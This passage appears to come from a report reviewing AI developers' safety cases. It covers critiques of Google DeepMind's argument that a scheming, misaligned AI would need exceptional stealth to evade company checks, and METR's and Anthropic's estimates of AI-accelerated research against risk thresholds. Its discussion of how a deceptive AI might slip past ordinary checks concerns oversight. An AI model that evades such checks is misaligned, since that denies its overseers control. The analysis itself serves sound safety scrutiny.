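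As a result, they had to guess what Google DeepMind meant on several important points. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so they chose their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether the safety case was meant to cover harm from mistakes, or whether Google DeepMind had used it in deciding to release the model.

These gaps affected one of their main objections. Google DeepMind claimed that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents that ordinary checks had failed to prevent. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in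 45 minutes.

The Knight Capital loss is smaller than the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum. Google DeepMind could also reply that its argument was about scheming, and nobody in the Knight Capital or CrowdStrike cases was trying to avoid detection. The CrowdStrike example still shows that a company's normal checks can miss an extremely costly change, which weakens the claim that only an exceptionally stealthy change could get past them. A short conversation about whether the safety case covered accidents would have shown both sides how much they disagreed.

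### How Anthropic's later assessments changed

Anthropic's later system cards put more emphasis on how much AI speeds up the company's research. In July, Anthropic justified its judgement on Claude Opus 5 by saying that the model wasn't close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and didn't cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August updated its threshold for automated AI research.

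Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reported that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends, and that METR's testing was consistent with a low risk. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

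Neither September summary cites a count of staff who thought the model could replace a researcher. Anthropic may still ask its employees, but the summaries' judgements refer to measured acceleration and outside testing, which the Opus 4.6 decision didn't rest on. The change also addresses METR's objection that AI could speed up research dangerously before it replaced researchers.

Outside review did not grow in proportion to the assessed risk. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the August assessment raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and noted signs that automated research was accelerating. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the assessment but had not done so.

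METR instead spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research to make its own estimate of the acceleration, and published the results on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

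METR also used informal Slack polls and interviews, in which staff with the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, but progress on the index had not clearly doubled. The two figures are compatible because people can become much faster at their own tasks without the whole company speeding up as much. Still, a developer that relied only on the staff's figure could badly overestimate how much its overall progress had sped up. METR had similarly warned that the earlier survey might underestimate what a model could do.

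Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

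Before that analysis appeared, the same evidence had led to a new dispute. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's next models on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz accepted most of Anthropic's risk ratings for them but rejected its decision that they hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research. He argued that Anthropic couldn't be confident of this when METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. He acknowledged that METR's figure referred to a different internal model, but thought the models were reasonably close in ability.

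If the threshold is still the doubling mentioned for Opus 5.5, METR's figures don't establish whether AI has reached it. METR's best estimate of 1.9 covers acceleration from all causes. If AI were responsible for two thirds of the increase, for example, it would have raised the pace to only 1.6 times the old rate. At the top of METR's range, the same share would mean 2.2 times. Anthropic would need to state whether its threshold applies to the best estimate, which would be below it in this example, or to the highest plausible one, which would be above it.
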